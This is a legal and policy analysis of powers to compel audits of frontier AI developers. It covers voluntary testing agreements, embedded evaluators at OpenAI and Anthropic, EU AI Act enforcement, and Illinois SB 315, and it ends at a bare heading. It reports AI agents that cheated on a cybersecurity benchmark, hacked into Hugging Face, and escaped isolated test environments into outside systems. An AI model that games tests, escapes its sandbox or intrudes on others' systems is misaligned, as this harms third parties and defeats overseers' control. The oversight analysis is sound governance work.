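# Legal Powers to Compel Audits of Frontier AI Systems, and How Concentrated Ownership Changes Them

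## Compelled audits, voluntary testing and the layers of the AI industry

A compelled audit of an AI system is an outside examination that the law requires the system's developer to undergo, with a penalty for failing to comply. Banks and listed companies have faced compulsory examinations for generations, but the companies that build the most capable AI models mostly have not. They have let outsiders examine their models voluntarily, on terms they helped to write. The laws that would make these examinations mandatory are recent, and some do not apply yet.

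Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Statutes often define them by the amount of computing used to train them, for instance more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The developer is the company that trains the model.

### What an examiner can ask about a safety promise

A developer might promise to test every new model before release for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to withhold any model that shows this ability until safeguards are in place. Developers usually make such promises in a safety framework, their written rules for identifying and reducing severe risks from their models. For example, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company tracks biological and chemical capabilities. Any model that reaches the level OpenAI calls "High" must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize"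 the risk before the company deploys it.

An evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what safeguards can prevent it from doing. For the bioweapons promise, an evaluator would put relevant laboratory questions to the model and score how much the answers would help a person without training. The score measures only the model, so nobody can tell from it whether the company would have held the model back.

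An audit is a structured examination of a model, or of the developer's safety practices, by someone other than the developer, against a stated standard. In a compliance audit, the standard is the developer's own framework. The auditor checks whether staff ran the bioweapons test before release, whether they ran it on the version that customers received, and how managers responded to the score. A developer can pass this kind of audit by running a weak test on schedule. In an adequacy assessment, the auditor asks whether the framework is good enough to contain the risk, including whether the test would have found a dangerous ability and whether the safeguards would hold against a determined user.

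Companies use these words more loosely. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines "third party assessments" as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about capabilities and safeguards. An assessment could meet that definition without checking whether the company kept its commitments.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, came close to an adequacy assessment in May 2026, when it reviewed the section on AI that speeds up AI research in a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about use of the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, wording and coarse questions. METR examined whether the report's reasoning was sound, whereas a compliance auditor would have checked whether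 Anthropic had produced the report.

Illinois chose the narrower of these examinations. Its SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The requirement starts on 1 January 2028.

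### The five parts of an audit power

Any legal power to audit a developer breaks down into five parts, and a gap in one of them can make the rest useless.

- Whom the power binds. A law may catch developers above a threshold of training compute or of revenue, as in Illinois, and a company just under the line owes nothing.
- What triggers it. Some duties recur on a fixed date. Others wait for a new release, a serious incident or a regulator's suspicion, and in the last case somebody has to become suspicious first.
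- What access it gives. With black-box access an examiner can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. White-box access extends to the weights (the numbers that training produces) and to the model's internal activations. Documents, training records and conversations with staff are separate matters again.
- Who does the examining. It may be the regulator's own staff, an expert whom the regulator appoints, or a private auditor whom the developer hires.
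- What happens on refusal. The answer may be a fine, a court order, a ban on selling the model, or nothing.

In a voluntary arrangement the last answer is nothing, and the developer usually has a large say in the other four.

### Testing by agreement

The US government tests frontier models because developers allow it to. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that date from August 2024. MeriTalk reported that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

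These agreements cover tests before a model's public release and assessments afterwards. They also provide that developers "may" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). A tester who asks a finished product for help with a pathogen will probably get refusals, and will learn little about what the model could do for somebody who got around them. A version without safeguards would show this, but the developer decides whether to supply it. The developer can also decline to take part at all. OpenAI calls its agreements with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute voluntary in its September 2025 post *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

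President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 did not change this. In January 2025 he had revoked his predecessor's AI order, which placed requirements on developers. The 2026 order brought back federal review of "covered frontier models" before release, but the review is voluntary (PPC Land, 2026).

In July 2026 OpenAI's internal agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had escaped onto the open internet from test environments that should have been isolated from it, and had got into the real systems of outside organisations, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts. Demands for mandatory audits predate these incidents. Illinois had its law before the Hugging Face break-in became public, and California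 legislators had put testing requirements into bills the year before. But the incidents made the subject a higher priority, and Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes the activity around them. California's governor signed two laws. One is on standards for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private auditors that a government licenses or designates to assess AI developers, and the other creates a registry of evaluators. Nearly 30 countries supported a statement calling for independent evaluations. In Congress, Representative Ted Lieu called for a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would write testing requirements into federal law. California also sued OpenAI, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI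 pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### The September pledges and the White House Accord

Meanwhile, the companies made their own offers. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier developers host outside evaluators in their offices. Until then third parties had mostly tested models through an external interface before deployment. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* defines an embedded assessor as one with employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documentation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final checkpoint, the saved version of a model that is released to the public, could not have caught the summer's Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development.

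Amodei wrote that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish. Anthropic could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised "employee-like access". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, soon objected to the redaction clause. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that a company which starts by reserving such a right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too harsh, since even a compelled audit would have to keep a recipe for a pathogen out of a public report. The harder problem is who decides what counts as proprietary, and under a voluntary scheme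 the developer has more leverage over that decision.

On 29 September, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the National Law Review, the accord has four layers. First, a company maintains internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator also checks them. Fourth, an independent board committee oversees the reports from both and ensures that the company deals with the problems they identify.

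A signatory can refuse a great deal without breaching the accord. The accord sets no auditor qualifications, test of independence or audit method, and it does not require publication, so a company could hire a friendly firm, ask it a narrow question and keep the answer private. A company that ignored the accord outright would face no penalty, and no federal agency supervises compliance. Trump called the document "morally binding". The signatories acknowledged that firmer rules might follow: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

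### What the companies had delivered by December 2026

Anthropic had largely done what Amodei proposed. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that in October the company gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk teams. Employees may share information with the researchers as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it found those redactions justified.

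But only METR had these terms. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers, and those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Anthropic also named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator. It pays Accenture directly, and the two already had a joint business group.

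OpenAI delivered less. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They do get to see things that outsiders seldom see, including unreleased models and training data. But OpenAI controls the edges of every assignment. METR will study misbehaviour in a single training run, the company's largest of its kind, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed something broader. Apollo has six people for four months. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, so it is hardly a neutral observer, though the terms it cites come from Apollo's own announcement.)

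Apollo's conversations with OpenAI staff are also limited. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts the Apollo team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive discussion, and no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. These restrictions handicap the assessors. Chiodo's other complaint about audits was that a million documents are no use to an auditor who cannot talk to people.

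Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the pilot's terms. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for further access and may ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment, and its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This exclusion is awkward because internal agents broke into Hugging Face. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, so OpenAI had very probably not met Altman's pledge.

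The blogger thezvi also notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessors will do a compliance audit, which would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce's review of the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests is closer to an adequacy assessment, for one small part of the whole. Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety at OpenAI until shortly before the announcement, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why these negotiations were happening at all after Altman's public promise.

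OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. OpenAI and Transluce intend to hold a longer second round in early 2027, and assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. OpenAI also says the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord. That may well be right, because the accord requires so little of an external audit that a developer can comply while falling well short of what its chief executive promised.

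The assessors did keep the right to complain. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's freedom to explain its own limits essential to the pilot. Apollo soon used that freedom. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that researchers at Nightingale, another AI safety group, thought the restrictions could leave Apollo without a definitive finding. Apollo can only tell the public, whereas an auditor acting under a statute might be able to turn to a regulator or a court.

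### The layers of the AI supply chain

Even a cooperative developer may not hold everything an auditor needs, because a frontier model depends on equipment and services that other companies often own. Specialised chips are the bottom layer of the AI supply chain, often called "the stack". Data centres house and power the chips, and cloud services rent out the computing capacity. Developers use that capacity to train and run models, which power products such as chatbots, search engines and office software. Any of these layers can hold evidence. For example, a cloud operator may have the logs of what an agent did, and the filter that blocks a bioweapons question may be part of the product rather than the model. Companies under common ownership that together control several layers form an integrated group. Google is one, with its own chips, cloud, models and products. Lawyers call two companies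 affiliates if one controls the other or if both have the same controlling owner. Statutes differ on the test for control, and the wording can decide whether an audit order addressed to the developer also covers the sister company that runs its servers.

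## The European Commission's power to question developers and test their models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a frontier model for testing and fine the developer if it refuses. The European Union's AI Act grants these powers, and the Commission's AI Office enforces the Act against general-purpose models. The office is small for the job. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

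The Act calls developers "providers". As Stan explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. All providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models "with systemic risk" have heavier safety duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the 10^26 threshold in some American statutes. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Developers replace their leading models so often that this grace period covers few of the strongest ones.

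### Alerts and complaints

Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts, whose members include the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, can give the AI Office a reason to examine a particular model. The panel may send the office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk, which would trigger the heavier duties. The panel must give its facts and reasons. The Commission may then use its investigative powers after informing the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, but an alert does not oblige it to act.

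Companies that build products on somebody else's model can complain under Article 89, and a well-supported complaint can be the factual basis for an inquiry, according to Mondaq. The AI Office has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. That channel may matter more than the panel, because the panel's experts work outside the companies and an employee may know about a skipped test months before anyone else does.

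### Information requests

Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over the documentation the Act obliges it to keep and any additional information needed to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

Article 91 lets the Commission ask a developer the questions an auditor would ask about compliance, such as how it tested whether its model could help someone make a bioweapon, without needing access to the model. But the answers are the developer's own account, and the article gives the Commission no right to interview the staff who ran the tests.

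### Evaluations, and what access they involve

The European Commission's *Article 92*, a consolidated text of July 2026, gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a model. The first is to assess whether the provider complies with the Act when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, so the office must request information before it tests. The second is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after a qualified alert. The words "in particular" mean that the office can also act without an alert. This second ground applies only to models with systemic risk and does not require an earlier information request.

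In both cases the AI Office must first consult the AI Board. The Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider beforehand about internal testing and safeguards. The Commission can appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, to carry out the evaluation on its behalf.

The Commission can then request access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let software send inputs to a model and receive its outputs, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API alone usually gives black-box access. Article 92 does not mention model weights, so a provider could have argued that it did not have to give access to them.

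The Commission addressed that argument in an implementing act, a type of secondary law that fills in the details of a statute. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which has applied since 10 August, lists weights among the forms of access the Commission may request, along with source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while someone interacts with it. An evaluator with the last of these could watch the model's internal activations as it answers a question about a pathogen, then change them to see whether a refusal holds. The access may extend to every level the provider grants its own employees.

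Two less noticeable provisions would help testers just as much. The Commission can set minimum connection speeds, so that a provider cannot comply by offering an interface too slow for thousands of test questions. It can also require the provider to stop logging the Commission's activity, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the test questions might train the next version of its model to pass the test.

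On paper, the Commission's power to access models goes well beyond what OpenAI gave its outside assessors in the autumn. But its requests must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so a provider could contest a demand for weights if API access would be enough. Employee-level access to a model also would not solve the trouble Apollo Research had in talking freely to OpenAI's staff, because neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation provides for interviews.

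### Orders, fines and rights of defence

If the Commission finds a problem, Article 93 lets it require a provider to meet the Act's documentation, copyright and representation duties for general-purpose models. It can require measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it from customers who already have it. The article uses the word "request" for these measures, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one.

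Under the second measure, the Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if it has evaluated the model; a worrying document is not enough. This makes the testing power more important than it first appears. A provider may avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make those commitments legally binding.

WSGR Data Advisor (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. Under Article 101, the same maximum applies if a company intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, fails to answer an information request properly, refuses to carry out a measure, or refuses to give access for an evaluation. The Commission can therefore fine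 a company for refusing a test even if the model is harmless.

Because the maximum fine is the same for refusing access as for a breach, a developer that expects an evaluation to uncover a grave breach and lead to a recall might prefer to refuse access and pay the fine. The Commission would then have to rely on its power to restrict the model, and the developer would surely challenge the restriction in court.

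Providers also have substantial protections. Article 94 gives them the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product safety enforcement. They must be told the exact grounds for a measure and what remedies are available, and they normally get at least ten working days to respond before the measure is taken. For fines, the implementing regulation gives a provider at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The provider can see the evidence cited against it, with redactions, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the full file. The Commission must impose any fine within five years of the conduct. Each information request or demand for access restarts the five-year period, up to an overall limit of ten years, which is extended if the case goes to the Court of Justice. The court can cancel, reduce or increase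 the fine.

The implementing regulation also appears to go beyond procedure. In urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage, the Commission may order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement. The Commission adopted the regulation under provisions that let it organise evaluations and proceedings for fines, and Article 93 does not mention interim measures. A provider whose launch was blocked could argue that only the EU's legislature can create such a power. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the regulation only settles when it may do so. I am not confident about which side would win.

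### Outside evaluators under Article 55 and the Code of Practice

None of these provisions requires a developer to hire an outside examiner. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions "internal or independent external testing". A provider could read this as permission to have its own staff do all the testing.

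The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further, but it is voluntary. The European Commission says it sets out how providers can demonstrate compliance, "including through external evaluations". *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, Elon Musk's company signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

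In the Safety and Security chapter, signatories undertake to have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. There are two ways out:

- The signatory can show that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks it has already found acceptable. Relevant evidence includes benchmark scores no higher than the older model's and the absence of new features likely to add risk.
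- The signatory has looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and has failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The exception for similar models makes sense for a minor update. A new flagship should rarely qualify, because companies release flagships for their greater capability, but the company is the first to judge whether a model qualifies. The exception for failed searches depends on how many evaluators exist and who counts as qualified. The AI Office was still consulting experts on qualifications.

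A signatory to the Code that skips an external evaluation without a valid excuse has not automatically broken the law, because the Commission would still have to show a breach of Article 55. A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, must satisfy the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, which may or may not include an outside evaluation. The AI Act's compulsory audit is therefore the Commission's own evaluation under Article 92.

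### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's account gives 29 August. The earlier date is very probably right, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026), published on 26 August, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had already received requests. Mätzler's firm also represents providers, and 29 August was a Saturday.

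One group of requests required more than 30 companies to explain how they complied with copyright and transparency rules. These companies had not published adequate training-data summaries and had stayed away from informal talks with the AI Office. The other group of requests concerned safety and security. According to Nemko Digital, the Commission wanted evidence of measures to stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked what access providers gave to external evaluators, what they did with the evaluators' safety recommendations, and how they monitored use after release. The Commission could thus use a legal power to check companies' voluntary promises under the Code.

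The Commission did not name the companies in the safety group. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that the group included developers of some of the most advanced models.

The AI Office titled the document "Simple request for information", so it is unclear whether anyone had to answer. In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. The company must answer a request made by formal decision. Mondaq describes the same distinction in the AI Act's rules for AI systems, which are products such as chatbots rather than the models inside them.

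Article 91, which covers models, does not draw this distinction. A provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 lists failure to comply among the grounds for a fine, so the recipients almost certainly had to reply. A company that wanted to stay silent could point to the document's title and to the warning required in each request, which covers false and incomplete answers but not silence. That argument is weak given the wording of Article 101.

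### The questions about the summer's incidents

In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins by their agents. It had been talking to both companies since July, before its powers began. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, states that the AI Office sent formal requests after it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European organisations and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. It sent two requests to each company and received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

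On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Neither company had been fined.

Formal proceedings would be a step towards a fine, but the implementing regulation allows the Commission to use its other powers, including model evaluations, before it opens proceedings. If the Commission finds the November replies insufficient, it will have met the condition for a compliance evaluation under Article 92.

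The Commission may not yet have the facilities for an ambitious evaluation. etailment, citing the German technology site Heise, reported that the Commission was building its own secure test environments for the most advanced models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. The Commission gave no details of the models it would test there. Security matters most if the regulator holds a frontier model's weights, because it then becomes another target for thieves. The Commission could instead test on the provider's own infrastructure, which the regulation expressly allows, with logging switched off.

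### Models that never leave the company

The October requests exposed a disagreement over whether the Act applied to the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question on 14 October. OpenAI's findings make it hard to avoid because, as Andrš notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026), the company's technical report attributed "the broadest confirmed role" in the Hugging Face break-in to a research model that it used only internally.

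The argument that the Act does not cover models kept in-house starts with its scope. Under Article 2, the Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, which a company that keeps its model in-house has not done. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". Article 2 also excludes models made solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before release. The legislature evidently wanted companies to be able to experiment without regulatory supervision.

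The preamble that explains the research exclusion also limits it. Under recital 97, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu (2024), the obligations apply once a company markets the model after its research. The recital also exempts a provider's use of its own model for "purely internal processes", but only if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a company's commercial chatbot might not qualify. A recital cannot override an article, but it can help a court interpret one.

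The Act also applies in part during training. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, and it may learn this before training ends. Article 55 covers risks that arise from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) reports the Commission's view that the obligations apply throughout a model's lifecycle, starting with the large pre-training run, the first and most expensive stage of training. If an internal research version came out of the same run as a product on sale, the Commission could treat them as one model.

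*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) describes four ways Article 2 might cover internal use and identifies the scientific research exception as an especially complex obstacle.

A Commission official offers a different theory in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official says that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they take effect if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This theory fits the text poorly, even though an escaped agent can do real damage. Companies place a product on the market by supplying it, and OpenAI did not supply its research model to Hugging Face by losing control of it.

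The people who spoke to Bloomberg described a stronger argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission could base this argument on the duties OpenAI and Anthropic already have as providers of models on sale. It would work best if a released model, or an internal version from the same pre-training run, took part in the break-in. For a wholly new model that the company has never sold and uses only for research, the exclusions look strong, and the Commission would probably need a court to agree with its reading of the recital.

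The dispute affects the power to test more than the power to ask questions. Article 91 concerns a provider's compliance, so the Commission can ask any company that sells a systemic-risk model how it manages risk during development. Article 92 gives access only to "the general-purpose AI model concerned". If the research model falls outside the definition, the Commission has no right to test it, even if the company's answers describe it.

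### Entry to premises

The AI Office has no express power to enter a provider's premises when it investigates a general-purpose model. Articles 88 to 94 of the Act govern the supervision of these models, and none of them is about inspections. Their headings, as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5*, cover enforcement, monitoring, alerts, information requests, evaluations, measures and procedural rights.

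The Commission can arguably still require testing at a provider's own site. The implementing regulation mentions "internal access" and access to the infrastructure that hosts a model, and Article 92 allows "further appropriate technical means". If a provider keeps a model's weights on machines with no outside connection, an on-site test may be the only workable one. The Commission could require this in its access decision and fine a provider that refused.

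However, access to a terminal that the provider has set up is much narrower than a power to search offices or question engineers. The legislature granted those powers explicitly for certain AI systems. According to Mondaq, Article 75a lets the AI Office inspect premises and interview people when it investigates these systems, which include products built on a model by the model's own provider or an affiliate. There is no matching article for models, and the omission looks deliberate. An implementing act cannot add a power of entry that the statute leaves out.

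The AI Office might gain entry to a developer's premises by investigating one of its products. OpenAI builds ChatGPT on its own models, so an inspection of ChatGPT under Article 75a could turn up evidence about the underlying model. But the inspectors would have to stay within the subject of their investigation, which would exclude an internal research model with no connection to the product. Commission officials also cannot inspect the San Francisco headquarters of OpenAI or Anthropic without the consent of the United States.

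## Laws that make developers hire an outside auditor: US states and the FRONTIER Act

A government without enough engineers to test frontier models can require developers to hire an outside auditor that has them. The law already does this for company accounts, requiring an audit that the company pays for. Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers, but the requirement does not start until 2028. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create stronger federal audits. Whether it would override the Illinois requirement depends on how Congress words one clause.

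### Illinois SB 315

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes SB 315 as the third state law built on the same template, after those of California and New York. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, sets out the audit in section 10. Law firms' summaries of the signed Act match that version on the start date, the audit standard and the penalties.

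The Act defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages. The audit duty applies only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue is an odd proxy for danger, because a start-up that has raised billions but sold nothing does not have to be audited, however capable its model.

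Each year, a large developer must retain a third party to audit its compliance with section 10. That section requires the developer to do several things:

- publish a safety framework and follow it;
- publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, including its assessments of catastrophic risk;
- send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models;
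- avoid materially false statements about these risks and about its compliance with the framework.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control.

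The Illinois statute's wording supports only a compliance audit. It requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer sets its danger thresholds and applies safeguards, but it sets no minimum for either. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* makes the audits sound like adequacy assessments by describing them as examining "model risks and mitigations".

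This gives companies an incentive to promise less in their frameworks, or to promise it more vaguely, because failure to follow the framework is a punishable violation and the auditor must report every material deviation from it. The best check on this is probably the auditor's duty to assess internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. A company whose safety chief cannot delay a launch might get an embarrassing report even if its framework is well worded.

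### What the Illinois auditor sees, and who sees the audit

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The text does not mention interviews with staff or access to the model. An auditor could argue that "materials" includes the model, but would have a weaker case for interviewing staff, such as the engineer who ran a bioweapons test.

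The developer can also impose security protocols, such as restricting note-taking and copying or requiring the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. These precautions are sensible for a file on pathogens, but the Act does not require them to be proportionate. A developer could therefore put ten thousand pages in a locked room, forbid note-taking and claim to have complied.

The report goes to the developer. Within 30 days the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. It can redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but must describe and justify what it removed. The officials can ask to see the report, but the developer can redact that copy too. Section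 10 does not oblige a developer to give the state an unredacted report, though legislators evidently thought the state might obtain some, because the Act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act lists failure to have the audit done as a violation but not obstruction of the auditor, so the attorney general would have to argue that an audit without proper access is not the audit the Act requires. That argument should succeed in a flagrant case. Even then, a company with $20 billion in revenue would pay at most 0.005% of it for a first violation, compared with a European maximum of 3%. The Act also does not let the state suspend a model when an audit goes badly.

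Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience working with specialists in frontier model safety, and to follow generally accepted auditing standards, though few exist for frontier AI. It does not license them. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay until 2028 gives the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. The Act sets no deadline for completing the first audit, so the public may not see a summary until late 2028 or later.

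### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to disclose, for each new frontier model, how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing its risks. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. According to MultiState, advocates wanted an audit requirement in both California and New York, but neither state kept one in its final law.

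New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended by S.8828, it follows the same template of published frameworks, transparency and incident reports. It does not require an audit, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that neither state has an equivalent of the Illinois audit.

Without an audit, the state depends heavily on insiders to learn that a developer's published account is false. California's SB 53 helps by letting employees with safety responsibilities sue over retaliation, obtain court orders and recover their lawyers' fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A lawsuit after the fact is a poor substitute for an annual audit, but an employee may know exactly which test the company skipped.

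California has since passed laws about the auditors themselves. SB 813 covers standards for IVOs, and AB 1405 creates the registry of evaluators, but neither requires a developer to hire an auditor. In Executive Order N-9-26, the governor told state agencies to move faster on both laws and to consider embedded verifiers, but the order does not create an audit duty either.

California's rules for auditors don't require anyone to hire one, but they could complement those of Illinois, which will require audits without licensing auditors. A firm recognized by California could cite that recognition in Illinois as evidence of competence, and developers would find it harder to pass off a friendly consultancy as an expert.

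### The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit

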